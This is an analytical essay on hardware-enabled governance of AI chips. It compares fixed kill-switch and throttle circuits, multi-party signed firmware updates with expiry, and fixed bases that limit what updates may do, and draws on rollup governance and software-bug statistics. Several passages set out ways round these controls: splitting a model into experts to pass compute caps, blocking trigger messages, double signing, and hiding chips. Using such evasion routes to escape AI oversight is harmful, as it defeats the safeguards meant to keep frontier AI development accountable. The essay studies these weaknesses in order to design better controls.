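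A bigger gap in the defenders' case is that a narrow technical power can still give the issuer broad influence. An issuer that cannot read an owner's work can demand to see it before renewing the licence, and an owner who refuses loses the use of the chips. Law or a treaty would have to set the rules on what the issuer may ask for.

The off-switch also limits only the licence issuer. The manufacturer can still send signed updates to the rest of the chip's firmware, and one of those could make the chip report its location. Petrie's blocks treat everything outside them as untrusted, so a firmware update could not unlock the chip, but it could stop the chip because ordinary firmware might well carry the licences to the blocks.

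Petrie himself would like more than a counter. He suggests that future blocks could permit only particular models or approved workloads and keep a tamper-resistant record of what the chip has computed. These features would return some of the judgement to the chip, but the blocks would need to recognise a model or a workload. That takes more logic, with more ways to get it wrong, which weakens the argument for never patching it.

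### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

In July 2026 a Princeton group proposed another kind of fixed circuit, which slows AI work by restricting the chip's memory system (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*). Of the group's four designs, one reduces the usable space in the L2 cache, the on-chip memory that all the processing cores share, another delays each request to that cache, and two limit how fast data can move. In simulations of an NVIDIA A100, the predecessor of the H100, cutting a single resource to an eighth reduced performance on some AI tasks by up to 80%. Six other programs, from scientific computing to graphics, mostly slowed far less. A regulator could therefore respond to a suspicion without shutting down a whole data centre.

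The controls could switch between settings during use, but the settings themselves probably could not be changed after manufacture. A trigger can switch the chip from one level of throttling to another in a single clock cycle, but the designers choose the available levels in advance and give software no way to reach the circuits. Ma and colleagues describe no method for adding levels or correcting an error later. They note that the table for the cache restriction could go in read-only memory or, at a higher cost, in rewritable storage, which is the only option that would allow a later change.

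A fixed throttle depends on what AI workloads look like when the chip is designed. In tests by Ma and colleagues, delaying the L2 cache slowed answer writing by 80% but prompt reading by only 3%. Restricting the cache's size produced almost exactly the opposite pattern, mainly slowing prompt reading. If later models used memory differently, a fixed throttle could lose much of its effect. Ma and colleagues expect the general pattern to hold on newer chips, but say the exact figures may shift. They ran finished models and did not test training, so their results do not show how well a throttle would enforce a training cap.

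Ma and colleagues leave open what should trigger the throttle. One option is an on-chip classifier that detects dangerous model behaviour, but it would almost certainly need updates as models changed, so the patching problem would return. The other is a signed message from a trusted authority, for which they cite Petrie's blocks.

In an undergraduate thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, Forzani (2026) had already designed a trigger circuit and tested it on two simple open GPU designs. The circuit takes about 1,400 clock cycles to check a 64-byte message against a secret key and a counter stored on the chip. Petrie's chip stops unless a message arrives, but Forzani's runs normally until one does, so anyone who controls the chip's incoming data could try to block the message. Forzani tried to hide it in ordinary-looking sentences, but his analysis found that statistical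 tests could pick them out. If the issuer lost its key, Petrie's chips would all stop, while Forzani's would keep running and nobody could slow them down.

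## The case for rich logic patched under shared control

Another answer to the patching paradox is to keep rich logic, accept that it will need patches, and divide the power to patch among parties who do not trust one another. This approach does not restrict what an update can do, so the protection depends on how many rivals must sign it.

 The flexHEG reports work the idea out in most detail, and they start from how badly fixed rules would age.

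### Why the rules and the code would have to change

Chips stay in use after the assumptions behind their rules go out of date. Petrie and Aarne cite an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI suggesting that a generation of chips remains useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, then after three years a run of about 4 × 10²³ operations could train a model that took 10²⁵ at the start. A cap fixed at 10²⁵ would then let through models as capable as the ones it was meant to stop.

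Developers would also redesign their models to fit under the cap. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give the example of a mixture of experts, a model made of several neural networks that each handle some of the inputs. The experts exchange little data, so the chips training one of them cannot easily detect that it belongs to a larger model. Eight experts trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations each would pass a cap of 10²⁵, although the whole system used 1.6 × 10²⁵. Petrie and colleagues expect more evasions of this kind and rely on updates to stop them. They also note that smaller experts make a worse model.

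Strict rules also become outdated. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers firmware that permits only approved functions, such as training on no more than 16 chips at once or training only models that an international authority has approved. Someone would then have to sign an update before anyone could use a new, harmless technique.

A flaw in the enforcement code is more urgent to fix than an outdated rule. Aarne and Petrie model an agreement between two blocs that can each stay in or defect. They value the agreement at 1 and either losing an AI race or a catastrophe during one at 0. A bloc gains by defecting first if W × (1 − D) × P is greater than 1, where W is the value it puts on winning the race, D is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and P is the first defector's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. With W at 1.5 and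 D at 10%, a bloc gains by defecting first only if P is above about 74%.

A software exploit that frees one bloc's chips from the rules while its rival's chips stay bound could push P past that line. If P is 60%, defecting is worth 0.81 and the bloc stays. If P is 90%, defecting is worth about 1.2 and the bloc leaves. A patch within weeks would shorten the lead and keep P low, whereas a flaw in fixed logic would last as long as the hardware. Aarne and Petrie do not include patches in the model, and its result depends heavily on W. If W is 2, the line falls to 56%. They also think that an agreement based only on verification would probably be more stable than enforced rules, because a bloc that caught its rival cheating could drop its own limits at once. The model is therefore a good reason to patch an enforced ruleset but a weaker reason to have one.

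### How a chip would approve an update

Petrie and Aarne write out the approval check in pseudocode. Its inputs are the new firmware file, a list of signatures with their signers' names, a table of each authorised signer's public key, and the number k.

1. The check computes a fingerprint of the whole file with SHA-256, a standard function that reduces any file to 256 bits.
2. It takes the first signature and skips it if the signer is not in the table.
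3. It also skips the signature if it has already counted that signer, so no state can sign five times.
4. It tests the signature against the fingerprint with the signer's public key, and adds the signer to the count if the test succeeds.
5. It repeats this for the other signatures. As soon as the count reaches k, it approves the update. If the signatures run out first, it rejects the update.

Rollback protection is a separate check, which the pseudocode leaves out.

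A chip could also use a lower k for parameter changes, as Petrie and Aarne suggest. This is safe only if the route that handles parameter files can write nothing but the parameters. Otherwise the smaller group could install new firmware by labeling it a parameter change.

The power to change the list of signers would let five of seven states expel the other two, but it would also let the states replace a stolen key. A thief who stole one state's key would hold only one of the five signatures needed.

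### Approvers with a veto

Aarne and Petrie start from a stricter arrangement, in which all of a small set of approvers must sign. The approvers would be major states or blocs, and the manufacturer would put their public keys into the guarantee processor when assembling the device. Aarne and Petrie think major states would insist on a veto, because in a k-of-n vote the others could combine against a state with too few votes to block them, perhaps to force it to share its technology. Blocking takes more than n − k votes, which is three in a five-of-seven scheme. (Aarne and Petrie put it at n − k, but two votes against would leave five, enough to pass the rule.) Smaller states could share one veto as a bloc.

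If every approver has a veto, a new rule passes only when the approver least worried about AI agrees to it, and each extra approver slows agreement. Requiring unanimity also means that a lost key can never be replaced, because the update replacing it would need that key's signature.

No approver can rewrite the rules alone, but one that can make its own chips could gradually leave the scheme by building them without guarantee processors. Aarne and Petrie expect this to take long enough for the others to react. Updates would not reach older chips either. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that these will run for years with limited or no guarantees.

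### Why silence becomes a shutdown

Approving an update does not make anyone install it. Aarne and Petrie therefore give each update a lifetime of one to three months, tracked by a clock in the device. When the lifetime ends, the device locks down or, in some designs, falls back to a baseline ruleset. The approvers could lengthen the lifetime as the firmware became more reliable, or shorten it if AI began to change faster than the rules.

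If updates are optional, the current firmware keeps running when a government ignores a request for its signature. If firmware expires and every approver must sign the next version, a government that ignores the request stops every chip in the scheme on a known date. With a 90-day lifetime, each approver has this power about four times a year. An approver can use it without proposing anything or winning a vote, and a collapsing government could cause the shutdown by accident.

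Ma and Forzani object to full-chip kill switches because not every threat calls for a complete halt, and a halt would disrupt other work on the same system. Expired firmware would cause the same problem on a larger scale, stopping every governed chip whatever it was running.

Aarne and Petrie's remedy is to let a smaller group of approvers, such as a majority, extend the lifetime of the firmware already in use, while new firmware would still need every approver. An extension contains no new code, so the smaller group could not use it to add a rule. For operating licences, they suggest that a signature from any one of several major states might be enough. No one's chips would then stop unless all of those states refused to sign.

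They also describe the opposite view, that AI development should continue only while every major party consents, which would make the shutdown power desirable. They think this would be most feasible if the power applied to research chips but not to those running finished models in critical systems. The 2024 interim report raises a milder alternative to expiry, in which up-to-date devices would not cooperate with outdated ones, for example by not sending them frontier models. Petrie and colleagues were unsure whether that would be enough to make owners update.

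Nobody has shown that any of these schemes would hold against a determined state, and Ansari cites a source that describes hardware-based remote enforcement as "highly speculative" and "unproven".

### Three blocs and one flaw

Suppose blocs A, B and C have one signature each and the current firmware lasts 90 days. On day 10, A's engineers find a flaw that lets an owner run any workload, and evidence that C is already using it. They finish a patch on day 20, but C refuses to sign it.

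| Signatures for new firmware | Signatures for an extension | From day 20 | From day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | No extensions | Nobody can install the patch | A's and B's chips stop, and C's may keep running |
| Three | Two | Nobody can install the patch | A and B extend the flawed version |
| Two | Two | A and B patch their chips | C has to install the patch or stop |
| Two | One | A and B patch their chips | C extends the flawed version for itself |

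C does best if new firmware needs all three signatures and nobody can extend the old version. If C's exploit also defeats the clock, C will have the only working chips on day 90. A and B also know about the flaw and could use it before then, but that would end the agreement they were trying to save.

If two blocs can sign an extension, C can't stop everyone's chips, but each 30-day extension gives C another 30 days to exploit the flaw. Two blocs could also use extensions against the third. A and C could sign one, install it on their own chips and withhold it from B, so that only B's chips stopped. Aarne and Petrie note that two of three approvers could use their hold over extensions to make demands of the third.

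The patch is approved if two signatures are enough for new firmware, but C does not have to install it until day 90, so C can use the flaw for 80 days after A discovers it. For most of that time, only A's and B's chips follow the rules. Short operating licences would shorten this period. If A and B could issue week-long licences, they could require the patched version from day 20, and C's last old licence would expire by day 27. This helps only if the exploit does not also bypass the licence check.

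The two parties that signed the patch without C's consent could also sign a rule aimed at C, even if there were no flaw to fix. C would know this before joining and would probably demand a veto, which would recreate the situations in the first two rows of the table.

### Signing two versions at once

In the last row, C alone keeps the old version in use. Aarne and Petrie describe a more secretive form, often called double signing. All the approvers sign a stricter update, and then one of them quietly signs an extension of the old firmware for some of its own data centres. Nothing on those chips can show that a newer version exists.

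Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this harder but makes hostage-taking easier. Remote attestation, in which a chip proves which version it is running, would expose an approver whose chips reported the old version. Rollback protection would stop updated chips from returning to the old version. But an approver could claim that some chips were lost in transit and move them to a secret data centre, where they would not report to anyone.

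Aarne and Petrie's most direct remedy is a signing device. Each approver's private key would be stored in a guarantee processor that numbered signatures in sequence and recorded the period each one covered. Once the device had signed new firmware for days 90 to 180, it would not sign an extension of the old firmware for any of those days. They leave the details to further research.

Some of those details look difficult. The signing device works only if no copy of the key exists elsewhere, but governments will want backups. Petrie and Aarne point out that proving an approver did not sign something would probably take evidence from every device that holds the approver's key. An emergency patch replaces firmware before the old firmware's lifetime ends, so the device would have to permit some overlaps and forbid others. The device also runs its own firmware, which somebody has to be able to patch.

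### Emergency routes

A high signing threshold protects against abusive rules but delays fixes. To see how much, suppose seven parties decide independently, and each has a 10% chance of being willing to sign an abusive rule and a 10% chance of failing to sign a genuine fix in time.

| Signatures needed | Chance that an abusive rule passes | Chance that a genuine fix fails |
|---|---|---|
| Seven | 0.00001% | 52% |
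| Five | 0.02% | 2.6% |
| Two | 15% | Under 0.001% |

A five-of-seven rule does well on both counts, which is the best argument for dividing authority without requiring unanimity. But allied governments do not decide independently. If three of the seven always act together, they can block a fix by themselves, and the chance that it fails rises to about 10%.

Adding a two-signature emergency route to the five-signature rule would raise the chance of abuse from 0.02% to 15%, even when there was no emergency. A designer could make emergency patches expire after ten days unless five parties confirmed them. But a patch that can replace the whole engine can also replace its expiry code, so that code would have to be in a part of the logic that no update can change.

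Hurried patches are also more likely to be faulty, and rollback protection stops owners from returning to the version that worked. If the fault is in the update code itself, the chip may not be able to install a fix either. The interim report leaves open how to recover from a bad update without weakening security.

### Whether the signers can check what they sign

Five signatures give little protection if the signers have not examined the code. A government with few chip engineers might sign whatever an ally has signed, so five approvals could rest on one review. Even experts with plenty of time can miss a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle flaws in two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, both of which were public.

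The flexHEG designers' main reply is to make the code open source, so that outsiders can look for what the approvers missed. Under the design in the interim report, chip owners could even compile the firmware themselves. That requires a reproducible build. Compilers, the programs that turn source code into firmware, often record details such as the time or folder names in the finished file, so two people who compile the same source can get slightly different files, and the approvers' signatures won't match both. A reproducible build removes these differences, so any approver or owner can compile the published source and check that the result is exactly the file the approvers signed.

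A published update log would show whether everyone received the same file. Each new entry in this public list depends on a fingerprint of the earlier ones, so nobody can remove or alter an entry unnoticed. Web browsers use such logs to catch fraudulent website certificates. If a chip accepted an update or an extension only with proof that the log contained it, an approver could not secretly extend old firmware without help from whoever ran the log. The proof could come with the update or extension, so a chip could check it without an internet connection.

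These measures don't show that the published code is harmless, and they don't give reviewers more time. They also conflict with the need to keep an unpatched flaw private. Even if A publishes nothing, it has to show the flaw to at least four other governments to collect five signatures, and any of them could exploit it before the patch is out. Petrie and colleagues imagine AI systems writing new verification frameworks while other AI systems, given at least as much computing power, scrutinise them. AI reviewers might shorten the audit of a patch in the same way, but each approver would need a reviewer it trusted.

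Rival blocs could avoid trusting each other's code if each supplied its own guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie describe a device with two processors, built by different blocs to the same specification, that locks down if their outputs don't match. Each bloc would write its own patches, and a backdoor in one processor would show up as a mismatch. This design would add to the cost, and both blocs would still have to trust the part that compares the outputs. Each bloc would also gain a new way to stop the other's chips, because it could lock the device by patching its own processor to produce different outputs.

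## The case for a fixed base that limits what updates may do

Requiring several parties to sign an update makes an abusive one harder to agree on, but an update with enough signatures can still do anything. A designer could also build a small fixed base that rejects certain updates no matter who signs them, while leaving the rich engine above it open to patches. Nobody can correct the base later, so any bug in it is permanent, as in a design that uses only small fixed logic. The approach makes sense only if the base is much smaller than the engine.

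Dalrymple has set out the most ambitious guarantees for a base. His specification divides three standard security properties between the owner and the authority. The owner keeps confidentiality, which means that nobody else can read the owner's data, and integrity, which means that nobody else can tamper with it. Both hold "regardless of any future updates to its firmware". The authority controls availability, which is whether the owner can run a computation. It keeps that control even if a foreign government secretly helps the owner to resist, but it may block computations only under policies that it has disclosed.

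These guarantees have to hold even though the proposal allows ten-minute policy updates and changes to the quorum. Its irreversible limits on later policies would also let an authority credibly promise never to restrict certain uses. But if the engine enforced those limits, a patch to the engine could remove them, so they protect the owner only as far as something below the engine enforces them.

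### Limits on the rules

The simplest limit is to treat rules as a table of numbers that the base checks for length and range. An engine patch can't remove this check, but it can change what the engine does with the numbers, so a cap could still be set at 10²⁵ and have no effect. To keep the meaning of the numbers fixed as well, the designer has to put the interpreter in the base, where nobody can patch it, and the rules can then express only what that interpreter supports.

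The range check is also easy to get wrong. Suppose the base accepts any new cap within 10% of the current one. An authority that issued a new policy every ten minutes could cut a cap of 10²⁶ operations to below 10²⁵ in 22 steps, in less than four hours. The base could instead compare each new cap with a minimum set at manufacture, but someone would have to choose a minimum that still made sense years later.

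Aarne and Petrie imagine using a ratchet, which only lets rules loosen, after a major AI accident. New devices would start by blocking every workload above a moderate size, and governments would add exemptions as they learned which workloads were safe. The first devices could go to data centres that only run approved, finished models. A base can easily enforce a ratchet on a single number, such as a cap that may only rise, if it also counts whatever the cap limits. For general rules, it would have to check that the new program permits everything the old one did, and no base can do that reliably for arbitrary code.

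Even a perfect ratchet of this kind would prevent fixes that close loopholes, because those fixes make a chip stricter. If owners find a type of operation that the counter misses, the repaired counter will block training runs that the old one allowed, so the ratchet will reject the repair. Aarne and Petrie note that a ratchet also prevents the rules from being tightened in response to new evidence of danger. As training methods improved, workloads below the original threshold could become dangerous, and nobody could lower the threshold. They add that older chips with no governance logic would cause the same problem anyway.

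A baseline ruleset guarantees owners some uses of their chips that no authority can take away. Petrie and colleagues suggest two kinds of work that a device might always allow. It could run anything if it confirmed that it belonged to a small cluster with little bandwidth to the outside, since such a cluster could not secretly be part of a larger one. It could also run specific workloads that authorities had permanently signed as safe, such as a popular model with its safeguards in place. If authorities signed most popular models, chips used to answer users' questions could run without a licence, and only developers would need one.

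Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights, because under it nobody could use the chips to censor small models everywhere. The baseline would also make majority voting on rules easier to accept, since a state that disliked a new ruleset could let the old one expire and carry on under the baseline. However, a major state would probably not accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

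The baseline survives an engine patch only if the base can recognise a small cluster or a signed workload without the engine's help. That is a lot of logic to get right the first time, and Aarne and Petrie expect it to be out of reach for early devices. Petrie and Aarne describe a simpler, irrevocable fallback that runs the chip at reduced speed. That speed must be low enough to leave the authority meaningful control but high enough to be useful to the owner. If owners found a flaw in either fallback, they could deliberately let their rulesets expire to reach it, and nobody could patch it without their cooperation.

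A ceiling in silicon limits what an authority can permit. *Resourced Authority* describes a scheme in which people affected by an AI agent contribute a special currency for or against letting it run. The agent receives the compute that its net support justifies, up to a ceiling that is based on safety evaluations and that no amount of support can raise. If a designer hardwired both the ceiling and the counter, instead of relying on the paper's programmable layer, no engine patch could lift the ceiling, and a thief with the licence-signing key could not exceed it. But the ceiling wouldn't help an owner whose issuer was too strict, and a limit on each chip can't cap a training run, because a developer can add more chips.

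### Limits on new engine code

A base that controls only the rules still needs a way to handle a new engine. The most general one is to require every update to come with a proof that it avoids the forbidden behaviour. This limit survives engine patches because every new engine has to pass the same small proof checker. However, the definition of the forbidden behaviour becomes as permanent as the checker, and the authority can't ship an urgent repair until somebody has finished the proof. A designer could restrict the ten-minute updates to numbers within fixed ranges and require proofs only for the slower engine updates. Dalrymple expects AI to make such proofs much easier to produce.

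The base can also require the owner's consent to an update. Google (2018) described how the security chip in its Pixel 2 phone, which guards the keys to the user's data, accepts new firmware only with the user's password as well as a valid Google signature. Google can force an upgrade without the password, for instance on a returned phone that it wants to resell, but this wipes the secrets needed to decrypt the old data. Google's reason was that the few employees who could sign firmware might be coerced or tricked, which put both them and users at risk.

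Google calls this insider attack resistance. Slides from a January 2019 talk, *Insider Attack Resistance in the Android Ecosystem*, quote Android requirements that "strongly recommended" it for other phone makers' secure key storage and said it would likely become mandatory in a later release.

The Pixel chip shows that a company can sell a mass-market product whose updates need the owner's consent even when the company has signed them. This requirement is useful on a phone because the owner wants it to be secure, but the owner of a governed chip could withhold consent to keep a flaw that benefits them.

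The forced upgrade may carry over better. A governed chip could accept an update without consent but first wipe the owner's models, data and keys, so the new firmware could never read what the owner had stored under the old version. The owner would also know that something had happened. This comes close to Dalrymple's division, since the authority can interrupt the owner's work but can't read it. But the wipe doesn't protect anything the owner loads afterwards, and a data centre that lost its working data every three months would need copies elsewhere. An authority could also use repeated wipes as a punishment.

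The one-way link that Dalrymple requires protects confidentiality without any need to evaluate code, and he argues that even location checks could work over it. Satellites would broadcast signed signals, an antenna would pass them in through the link, and the device would work out its position and stop if it was in a forbidden place. This design suits a sealed training cluster better than chips that serve customers, because those chips have to send answers out.

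Petrie and colleagues doubt that a base that stops firmware from reporting chips' locations would keep those locations from the authorities. Nobody could justify trusting an entirely new device completely, so governments would probably want occasional physical inspections. Inspectors need a register of who owns the chips and where they are, so the authorities would have the locations anyway.

### Leaving updates to the owner

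Such doubts are partly why Petrie and colleagues lean towards verification without forced updates. They point out that this would give states no new coercive power.

An engine patch is then a threat only if the owner installs it. The main danger is instead to the partner, who has to trust a claim from a chip whose owner may know of a flaw in the engine version it reports. The base itself therefore has to measure the engine and sign its version number, since a flawed or malicious engine could report a false one.

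Owners could still bind themselves through what Petrie and colleagues call binding commitments. They propose that an owner lock its chips to a ruleset for a fixed time, with no way to undo the choice early, and that the chips prove this to others. Two rival states could each commit on condition that the other did. To reduce the risk of going first, they could take turns committing a few chips at a time. Each could also promise to renew well before its commitment ran out, so that a failure to renew would warn the other.

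If the engine stored the commitment, a new engine could ignore it, so the base would have to hold the commitment and its end date. The designer then has to decide whether the base lets a patch change the engine that applies the ruleset before that date. If it does, whoever signs the patch can weaken the commitment. If it doesn't, any bug found in the engine stays until the end date. A shorter commitment reduces that wait but is also weaker.

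Verification alone carries another risk. Aarne and Petrie warn that an agreement without enforcement could collapse suddenly, because every participant would still own many unrestricted chips and could switch them to forbidden work as soon as one side left. They don't claim a fixed base would solve this. The doubt that rule-makers would limit their own power also applies to every limit an authority would have to accept before the first chip was made.

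### Emergency powers that need proof of a bug

Blockchain developers have tried to let an authority make urgent repairs without letting it change the rules at will. A rollup is a network that processes transactions more cheaply than a blockchain such as Ethereum and posts a short fingerprint of the resulting accounts to that blockchain. A program on the blockchain holds the users' money and pays it out according to the fingerprints, so a false fingerprint could let a thief take everything. To prevent this, some rollups supply a mathematical proof with each fingerprint, and others accept a fingerprint unless somebody proves it wrong within a set period.

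These proof systems have bugs, so many rollups also have a security council that can override them. The proof system is like a policy engine, and the council is like an update authority. L2BEAT, a research group that monitors rollups, ranks them in *The Stages Framework* by how far they have limited their councils. Buterin (2025), a co-founder of Ethereum, explained the ranks in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* in terms of when the council may overrule the proofs.

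- At Stage 0, a simple majority of the council can overrule the proofs at any time.
- Stage 1 requires at least 75% of a council of eight or more people, and enough of them must come from outside the organisation that runs the rollup to block a decision.
- At Stage 2, the council may act immediately only on a bug that the blockchain itself can detect. Users must get at least 30 days to withdraw their money before any other upgrade takes effect.

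Optimism's *the endgame for decentralization in the op ecosystem is stage 2*, by the group behind a large rollup, lists three signs of such a bug: two independently written proof systems disagree, one system accepts valid proofs of two different results from the same data, or nobody manages to submit a valid proof for seven days.

The first two signs work because the same transactions can have only one correct result. If the system accepts two different results, at least one is wrong, and the blockchain can detect this without determining which. Such a contradiction shows that the code has departed from the rules, so it calls for a patch and not a rule change. A council can't produce a contradiction merely by disliking a rule, because code that applies the rule correctly gives the same result every time. A stuck system is weaker evidence because it shows that something has failed, but not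 that the code is wrong.

Requiring proof of a bug limits when the council may act, but not necessarily what it may do. A council that knew of a provable bug could keep it secret, then reveal it to force through an unrelated change. Optimism's list describes a narrower power for cases where two systems disagree, which lets the council only choose between them. A council with that power could pick the wrong result but couldn't add a new rule.

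The fallback can also be a weak point. Optimism launched a proof system in June 2024 and had to deal with bugs in it that August. According to L2BEAT's *Stages update*, an account controlled by the Optimism Foundation could switch the proofs off and rely on fingerprints from a trusted party. L2BEAT first considered this acceptable because ten of the thirteen council members could reverse a false fingerprint within a week. It later noticed a possible attack in which the foundation would switch the proofs off, bribe four members to do nothing, post a false fingerprint and take all the money seven days later.

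Only 8 of the 136 projects that L2BEAT reviewed under a revised framework in mid-2025 had reached Stage 1, according to Bankless' *eth ecstasy*. Developers also disagree about the order of the requirements. *Feedback and Counterproposal on L2Beat's Stage 1 Requirements Proposed Update*, a post on the forum of the rollup Starknet, argues for moving the provable-bug limit to a new Stage 3, which would mean protection from a malicious council.

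### Which bugs a chip could prove

A governed chip could use the same test. Like the flexHEG device with two processors, it would run two independently written engines and compare their answers, but a mismatch would open an emergency route for patches instead of locking the device. The base could detect a mismatch without analyzing either engine, though the comparison would expose only some bugs.

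| Problem | Evidence that a chip could check | Limit of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One engine wrongly allows a training run | The other engine blocks the same run | Both teams may have made the same mistake |
| A chip counts some operations twice | Its total is higher than the sum of the separate entries in its log | An entry that is itself wrong leaves no contradiction |
| The engine freezes on a certain input | It gives no answer within a set time | A missing licence can also stop a chip |
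| A developer trains one model as several small ones | None, because both engines correctly apply the rule as written | Only a rule change can help |
| A thief signs licences with a stolen key | Usually none, because the signatures are valid | The issuer has to learn of the theft some other way |

Wrong definitions and new ways round the rules are probably among the most serious problems for compute governance. Neither gives the chip anything to compare, so fixes for them would have to go through the slower route for rule changes. The protection requires this delay, since an authority that could treat any loophole as a bug could also call any new restriction a patch.

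Evidence is also harder to trust on a chip than on a blockchain, where everyone can check the same public data. If a chip accepted a signed log from another device, an attacker who extracted one device's key could fake a contradiction and open the emergency route everywhere. To avoid this, the authority could send the input that caused the disagreement, and each chip would run it through its own two engines. But any owner might be able to use that input to escape the rules until the patch was in place. An authority might also withhold licences to make chips look frozen, so the base would have to ignore stoppages caused by missing licences.

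L2BEAT warns that its stages measure how much power people have over a rollup, not how safe the rollup is. A team should give up its emergency powers only when the risk from the people who hold them exceeds the risk from bugs. Suppose a governed chip has a 10% chance each year of a serious flaw, and half of such flaws leave evidence the chip can check. Restricting emergency patches to provable bugs would then leave a 5% yearly chance of a flaw that nobody could fix quickly. If an unfixed flaw and an abusive update would do equal harm, the restriction is worth having only if the yearly chance of abuse is above roughly 5%. If serious flaws were ten times rarer, that threshold would fall to about 0.5%.

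## How many fixes richer logic needs

Whether to restrict emergency patches depends on how often serious flaws turn up. Nobody has measured that for governance logic because nobody has deployed a policy engine. The closest evidence comes from large programs whose developers recorded every change. A common estimate of defect density in well-written code is three to six errors per thousand lines, though most of those errors do not threaten security.

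### How long old flaws last

*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) tested whether OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, became safer with age. The study started from the version of May 1998, about ten million lines long, and searched the old source code to find which release had introduced each security flaw reported over the next seven and a half years. Of the 140 flaws, 87 were already in the starting version, and half of those took at least 2.6 years to be reported.

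Reports of the old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. From the growing gaps between reports, Ozment and Schechter estimated that 67.6% of the original flaws had been reported by the end. That would leave about 42 unreported, with reports still arriving at roughly nine a year. After five years, a plausible working life for an AI chip, the estimated share was only about 56%. If reports of flaws in a policy engine followed the same pattern, nearly half of the flaws would still be unreported when its chips were scrapped, though an owner might have found some of them.

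Rescorla's earlier study, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people find flaws in a program at a constant rate for years. Ozment and Schechter replied that his database did not reliably record when each flaw first appeared. Later evidence favours their view. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, followed OpenBSD to 2020 and found that its density of known flaws kept falling, although new code was not consistently safer than old code. A tenth of the flaws had lasted more than seven years.

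The link between more code and more flaws is less certain than the patching paradox implies. Ozment and Schechter compared the number of lines added in eight releases with the number of flaws found in them within four years. The correlation was positive (0.53), but eight releases were too few to rule out chance. The release with the highest density, 33 flaws per million lines, had added encryption and key-exchange software, and they suspect that security code attracts more people looking for holes. Governance logic would attract them too. Shi and colleagues found that small modules can also have high densities. The densest in OpenBSD was `su`, a short program that lets one user take on another's privileges.

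These studies provide little evidence about small firmware. Both programs are large and written in C and C++, which make memory errors easy. In a program of a few hundred lines, a single flaw produces a high flaw density. The counts also leave out unreported flaws.

Such counts may miss a policy engine's worst errors. In *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic describes logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a chip that counts some operations twice would report a plausible total without crashing, and only someone who knew the correct total would notice the error.

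### Fixes that need fixing

Developers also get repairs wrong. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined fixes to Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were incorrect and affected users. The share rose to 39% for concurrency bugs, which depend on the order in which parallel processes act and are likely in a cluster of guarantee processors exchanging logs. Developers who had never touched the files they were changing made 27% of the wrong fixes. This is a warning for any scheme in which engineers from several governments review code that none of them wrote.

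A newer count is much lower. Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, found 25,113 flaws in open-source programs with linked patches in the main American database of security flaws. The first patch was incomplete in 641 cases, and a patch introduced a new bug in 119, so at most 3% had a defective fix. But the database often lists only the first patch, so the true rate for security fixes is probably above 3%, though these data don't show how far above. The two counts also differ in scope, since Qi and colleagues looked only at security flaws, while Yin and colleagues sampled bugs in general.

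One of their examples shows how easily a fix can fail. A Linux file system read a number from disk without checking its size, and an attacker could make it too large. The first patch rejected anything above a maximum. But the program stored the number in a format that allows negative values, so it treated some very large numbers as negative and accepted them. The complete fix came 18 days later, and in the meantime the public first patch might have shown attackers where to look.

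If a fraction w of all fixes is wrong, each bug needs 1/(1 − w) fixes on average. That is 1.03 fixes if 3% are wrong and 1.32 if 24.4% are. At these rates, wrong fixes add at most about a third to the patch count, but they also leave bugs unfixed for longer.

### A small base against a large engine

Suppose, for illustration, that 0.5 defects per thousand lines survive testing and that attackers can exploit 5% of them. A fixed base of 2,000 lines would then contain 0.05 exploitable flaws on average, and a policy engine of 60,000 lines would contain 1.5. If flaws occur independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−m), where m is the average number. That chance is about 5% for the base and 78% for the engine.

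Shi and colleagues' data give a rough check on the assumed density. On average, OpenBSD contained 3.86 undiscovered flaws per million lines, and Firefox contained 45.94.

| Exploitable flaws per thousand lines | Chance of at least one in the base | Chance of at least one in the engine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 (OpenBSD) | 0.8% | 21% |
| 0.025 (assumed) | 5% | 78% |
| 0.046 (Firefox) | 9% | 94% |

At the highest of Yin and colleagues' rates, the engine would need about two fixes for its 1.5 exploitable flaws. It would also have more than 28 other defects, some of which would wrongly block permitted work and lead owners to demand repairs. If every defect were found, the engine would need about 40 fixes, or two in each quarterly update over five years. Reviewers could read that many, but the authority would have a legitimate reason to use its signing key throughout the chip's life.

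A flaw in the base is less likely than one in the engine, but it is permanent. Suppose a chip lasts five years and attackers are equally likely to discover a flaw at any point in that time. A flaw in the base would then stay open for 30 months on average. Since the chance of such a flaw is 5%, the expected exposure is 1.5 months. The engine's exposure is 1.5 flaws multiplied by the time it takes to get a patch onto every chip, so the two exposures are equal when patching takes one month. This break-even time does not depend on the assumed flaw density, provided both pieces of code are equally well written.

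| Fixed base | Chance of an exploitable flaw | Patching time at which the engine does equally well |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 lines | 5% | 1 month |
| 2,000 lines, with a tenth of the defects | 0.5% | 3 days |
| 10,000 lines | 22% | About 4½ months |

The fixed base is therefore riskier than the engine when the base is large or when the engine can be patched quickly. A base that had to recognise small clusters and approved workloads could easily reach 10,000 lines, and it would then be riskier than an engine that the authority could repair every three months. A design that puts a base beneath an engine carries the risks of both.

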